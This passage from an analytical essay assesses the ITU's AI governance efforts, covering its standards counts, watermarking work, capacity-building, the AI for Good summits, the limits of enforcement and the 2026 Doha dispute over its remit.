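Defenders reply that countries need a common understanding before they can agree on anything, and that many of them had never had a say. According to eTrade for all, Egriselda López of El Salvador, a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, argued that governments "cannot do it by themselves" and have to talk to others who already work on AI. Binding rules were not an option anyway. On 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for international oversight of AI as a "globalist plan", according to 15min's *Donaldas Trumpas atmetė tarptautinio dirbtinio intelekto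 reguliavimo galimybę*. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States would leave out several of the most important companies.

The reply is a good defence of holding the meeting, but it does not show that the meeting reduces any risk. Trump's position counts against the meeting as well as for it, because a discussion is unlikely to restrain a government that has already refused to be restrained.

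Lamanauskas would probably have put the responsibility on national governments. In a podcast interview at an AI for Good summit, which Mukherjee wrote up for the American Bazaar, he said that enforcement mostly falls to them and that ITU is there to help. This accurately describes how international standards work, but it is less comforting for a small country whose banks and hospitals depend on a model that a foreign company runs from abroad.

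### The Barbados summit

Four months later, Barbados raised this problem at a special summit on AI safety that it held with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier lab's models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Her idea would leave enforcement with national governments, as Lamanauskas had described, but it would work only if companies accepted such terms from a market of fewer than 300,000 people. In a video message, President Macron of France suggested a stronger measure, making access to markets depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security.

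At the summit, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that could not do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses. His proposal goes well beyond the Global Dialogue's mandate and resembles the minimum safety standards that the UN agencies said in 2024 might be needed.

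He also said that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a few companies. He wanted deep reform, though with the UN in the lead. By contrast, Lamanauskas emphasized in his 2024 speeches how much the UN already had.

In a Call to Action, the participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed shared regional pools of computing chips and urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. None of this is binding either. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks.

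## What he said ITU would contribute

When Lamanauskas closed AI Governance Day in May 2024, he said ITU was putting technical standards "at the core of our AI governance efforts". He said ITU would also help countries that were falling behind and give governments, companies and researchers a place to meet. ITU could do all of this without a treaty, which fitted his argument that the world should not wait for one.

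### How many standards, and of what kind

According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said ITU had 220 technical standards applicable to AI, about 100 of them finished and the rest in development. Three weeks later in Vilnius he said "around 200". By November 2025, ITU (2025) counted over 470 in a paper for a UN commission, again including unfinished standards, but did not give the number finished. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), written for its Council in March, has the same figure for "AI standards and related publications", so some of the 470 may not be standards.

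The word "AI" has a broad meaning in these standards too. One ITU group, which works on multimedia, had published more than 150 of them by November 2025, nearly a third of the total. Its subjects include video surveillance, the metaverse and intelligent vehicles, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). Other groups write standards for using AI to run phone networks, predict speech quality or monitor radio spectrum. Engineers need such documents, and an operator that buys AI tools from two suppliers will find them useful. But most of ITU's examples are about using AI, and few seem to limit what an AI system may do.

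Some of ITU's newer work is more closely related to safety. In March 2025 it adopted a standard, F.748.44, for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Its security group is drafting standards on threats to AI agents and on how to verify an agent's identity. This work begins to fill a gap in the UN agencies' 2024 white paper, whose annex had no title that referred to foundation models. A shared benchmark lets testers in different countries measure a model in the same way, but the test is voluntary, and a company can still release a model that does badly on it.

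### Watermarks and deepfakes

Lamanauskas's best example of what a standard can add was the labelling of AI-generated images and video. Most people would accept the principle that viewers should be able to tell when a picture is synthetic. As it stands, nobody can test whether a company complies with it. The writers of a standard have to settle some duller matters:

- where the label goes, for instance in a hidden pattern in the pixels (a watermark) or a signed record attached to the file;
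- how any other company's software reads it;
- which alterations it must survive, such as cropping or compression;
- how often a detector may be wrong.

Once they have done so, a laboratory can take a thousand labelled images, crop and compress them, and count how many the detector still recognises. A regulator who wants to write the principle into law then has something to cite.

Even with a perfect standard, a forger can use a model that adds no watermark. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that content is authentic, so the work also has to include detection.

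In Vilnius, Lamanauskas said that ITU had agreed to set up a collaboration on watermarking, authenticity and deepfake detection. According to EuroDIG's transcript, the partners included ISO and IEC, the two other main international standards bodies, and industry groups that work on recording where an image came from. The collaboration has since published two papers, one on technical standards and one on policy. In March 2026, almost two years after the announcement, ITU still described these papers as its "initial outputs".

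ITU seems to have moved faster on another of his concerns, AI's use of electricity and water. He had asked technology companies to publish their emissions. In its March 2026 report, ITU listed a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. Companies can now use a common method to report their emissions, but disclosure remains voluntary.

### Did ITU build the standards exchange?

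The Advisory Body's third recommendation was an AI standards exchange. A few months earlier, Lamanauskas had made a less specific promise that ITU would work more closely with ISO and IEC. He told the Vilnius audience that the three organizations had launched a unified framework for developing AI standards.

ITU and its partners have since held two summits on AI standards, in New Delhi in 2024 and in Seoul in December 2025. They also launched a database of standards and technical publications in July 2025, at an event called the International AI Standards Exchange. By March 2026 it held more than 800 entries from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE, a large engineers' association.

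ITU and its partners have built perhaps half of what the Advisory Body's experts proposed. The database has almost the same name as in the proposal and serves much of the purpose of the register the experts wanted. They also wanted standards bodies, companies and civil society to look for gaps together. One ITU group keeps a roadmap of existing and planned standards from various bodies, which would help with that. But deciding which standards are missing requires debate about what AI systems ought to do, and a database is no substitute for that debate.

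### The AI divide

Lamanauskas used "AI divide" to mean more than poor internet access. In Vilnius he said that, by some estimates, three countries had around half of the world's AI-related "presence", as the transcript puts it, apparently meaning patents. He also described a division of labour in which some countries make chips and foundation models while others supply raw materials and label data. A country could connect all its schools to the internet and still be limited to the lower-value work in the second group.

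He then added a "policy divide", citing ITU's own survey, which found that 85% of countries had no regulatory framework for AI and more than half of the respondents had no AI strategy. In Geneva he had said that ITU sent the survey to 193 countries, but he didn't say in either speech how many replied. ITU later dated the survey to 2023. Without the number of replies, we can apply the 85% only to the countries that answered. The worldwide figure could be higher if ministries with no AI policy didn't bother to reply, or lower if they were more likely to reply because they wanted help.

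The figure also leaves out ordinary law. A country with no AI framework may have privacy, consumer and medical device laws that cover much of what AI systems do. Lamanauskas made the same point about the UN's 50 instruments in the same speech. ITU launched a new edition of the survey in November 2025 and was still analysing the results in March 2026.

His remedy was mostly training. In May 2024 he announced the AI for Good Impact Initiative, which would get ITU's partners to share knowledge and assist developing countries. Under it, ITU set up an AI Skills Coalition that aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. ITU did not say in the training sections of its next two reports whether the coalition met that target. It did report that 253 people from 16 countries attended workshops in Asia and the Pacific, and that people from about 30 countries took a course in Geneva on governing AI, meant to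 help participants work out five-year plans together. ITU also plans AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries, with backing from Google's charitable arm.

The course is probably worth more than its size suggests, because a few trained officials can change how a small government buys and regulates AI. Still, the programme is modest. When ITU reviewed its AI work in 2025, it found over 100 activities and just over 40 staff actively working on them, and it has asked its Council for more money.

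Lamanauskas was more concrete about computing power. ITU runs competitions in which teams build AI models for practical problems, and he said that more than 8,000 people had taken part. Entrants without adequate computers could use a free platform. ITU now also offers a "sandbox", a shared set of computing resources, data, models and training for researchers, companies and policymakers. This access helps students in countries without data centres, but it falls far short of the need that the Advisory Body described, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to meet. A competition account is also no use to a government that wants to examine a frontier model.

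### AI for Good and AI Governance Day

Lamanauskas was proudest of the AI for Good summit. In Vilnius he described with some amazement the queue that had three weeks earlier circled the conference centre in Geneva. The 2024 summit and the WSIS event held with it drew about 6,500 people in person and 1,500 online. A year later, more than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended.

AI Governance Day, which opened the 2024 summit, was much smaller. Its morning round tables brought together 45 ministers or their representatives, 25 regulators, 25 UN officials and over 100 people from industry and academia. More than half came from developing countries. These countries make up roughly two-thirds of the UN's members, so this was a fair but not extraordinary showing. It compared well with initiatives outside the UN, since developing countries were absent from most of them. Lamanauskas recalled that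 a minister from Bangladesh had spoken for many of these countries about being left out.

The organisers also set up a live link to the co-chairs of the Advisory Body, who were meeting in Singapore that week. In her welcome, which appears in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Bogdan-Martin said ITU aimed to provide the most "inclusive, diverse, neutral, and global platform" for AI. That evening Lamanauskas, her deputy, used nearly the same words and said that AI for Good had become such a platform, so the phrase was evidently ITU's rather than his own.

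He closed the day by listing what participants wanted: frameworks tied to ethics and human rights, technology and regulations that work together across borders, international standards, an end to digital divides, and shared resources such as computing power. Much of this matches what ITU had to offer. The participants may really have wanted these things, but people who come to an ITU meeting are more likely than most to think that standards are the answer.

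A meeting that can't decide anything can still matter if the right people attend, so ITU's claim can fairly be tested by looking at whom it includes. In July 2026 ITU announced an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that it had no members from civil society or academia, and that critics protested in an open letter. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that civil society groups are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. The American and Chinese governments were also absent.

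A year earlier, Lamanauskas had warned that giving civil society a few minutes to speak does not make a process multistakeholder. Civil society took part in the Geneva events but had no seat on the new body. As far as is known, Lamanauskas was not responsible for the list of members, but the lack of a civil society seat weakens the claim that he and Bogdan-Martin had made for the platform.

In the foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Bogdan-Martin described ITU's mission as a neutral platform where everyone has "a voice and seat at the table". This answers the complaint that AI governance leaves countries out, but not the complaint that talking changes little. The new commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker notes that after some 15 years of its advocacy, about a quarter of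 the world's population is still offline.

### Enforcement and the mobile phone analogy

Lamanauskas was open about what ITU could not do. He told Sanjay Puri, host of the "Regulating AI" podcast, that ITU was "not a beginning or end of all", and in the same interview he left most enforcement to national governments. Mukherjee's write-up is undated, but it gives ITU's age as 160 years, which points to the July 2025 summit.

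Puri also raised the different paths that the European Union, the United States and China were taking on AI. Lamanauskas replied that telecoms had seen such splits before. In the 1990s mobile operators chose between two rival technologies, GSM and CDMA, and a phone built for one would not work on the other, but the industry converged in time. He suggested that ITU's part in AI was to keep countries talking so that they could learn from each other and small countries were not left behind.

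The comparison holds for some problems. A social network has to be able to read watermarks from another company's image generator, just as a phone has to be able to decode the signal from a mast. In these cases everyone benefits from a common format, and failures are obvious immediately.

AI safety differs from phone standards in at least two ways. Phone companies converged largely because a bigger shared market meant cheaper equipment and more customers. But an AI developer saves money by skipping an expensive safety test, while much of the harm may fall on other people, so it can have a financial reason to avoid the stricter standard. A dangerous flaw in a model may also stay hidden until someone exploits it, whereas people notice when a phone has no signal. Governments also disagree about what AI should be allowed to do, which is harder to resolve than a disagreement about radio signals.

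Convergence was also slow. Operators began launching GSM networks in the early 1990s, and the two camps only settled on a common technology with 4G, around 2010. Lamanauskas had argued in 2024 that treaties take too long for AI, and by that measure a convergence as slow as the one in mobile would also take too long.

He may have become less hopeful himself. At the July 2026 summit, according to Stokel-Walker, he told a panel that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, which left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. Only the quoted phrase is certainly his, but the remark goes further than his 2024 speeches, in which the problem with treaties was their slowness rather than the large powers' unwillingness to agree. Relying on national frameworks and company policies means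 that a small country lives under rules that the EU, the US, China or a Californian company wrote for its own reasons.

### Voluntary standards and who writes them

Voluntary standards look more attractive if binding rules are out of reach. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standards bureau, called them the most practical place to start cooperating on AI. Philippe Metzger, who heads IEC, said following standards gives a company credibility and access to markets and makes it "more bankable". Governments can also make a voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into law or into their terms for buying software.

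These are good reasons for a company that needs customers' trust or an export licence, but weaker ones for a frontier developer whose product is already in high demand. The developers that most need watching can ignore a standard until governments adopt it or large buyers insist on it.

Stokel-Walker found that, at the 2026 summit, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was leading the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system, and Chinese experts led a new ITU group on AI for robots. Arnaud Taddei, the Broadcom strategist who chairs ITU's security group, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while his friends in China had planned and organised themselves. China is entitled to do this, and its role in drafting a test doesn't make the test worse. But American companies build many of the most capable models, and they are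 unlikely to care much about a benchmark they had little part in writing.

### The dispute over ITU's remit and the Doha conference

The United States has also questioned whether ITU should work on AI governance at all. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The argument came up at ITU that autumn, when member states were preparing to revise Resolution 214, their 2022 mandate for its AI work, at the conference in Doha.

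Anthony Rutkowski describes the American proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published a week before the conference. The proposal would have removed references to shared concerns about AI, barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. The new term came from the State Department, which in September had ordered its diplomats in international organisations to use it, as ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported. Rutkowski is not neutral, since he wants to keep the resolution, but he points out that the United States itself, jointly with Canada, had submitted one of the drafts from which the 2022 text was developed. He calls the five other proposals modest; they came from African,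 European, Arab and Asian governments and Australia.

ITU answers such challenges by saying that its members asked for the work. Its March report traced its AI programme to several resolutions, including one on AI standards from 2024 and one on AI in telecommunications development from 2025. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes what appears to be the second resolution, saying that Egypt proposed it and that it directs ITU to provide technical help and training, especially to developing countries. ITU's answer is legally sound, but its members could withdraw the mandate in a later resolution.

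The American text would have affected some of Lamanauskas's offers more than others. ITU could probably have continued its work on standards for networks and watermarks, along with most of its training. The text would have put at risk AI Governance Day and its successors, the course on AI governance, and ITU's share in running the Global Dialogue.

The conference ended on 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that member states reached consensus on priorities that will determine ITU's work programmes, including agreements on AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. The priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise for developing countries.

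So ITU's members endorsed standards and help for poorer countries, two of the three things Lamanauskas had offered. It is harder to tell what became of the American proposal, because a commitment to standards for security and interoperability fits both the old mandate and one that excludes ethics and regulation. The wording of the revised resolution would settle this, but when CircleID reported on 28 November, only authorised ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts.
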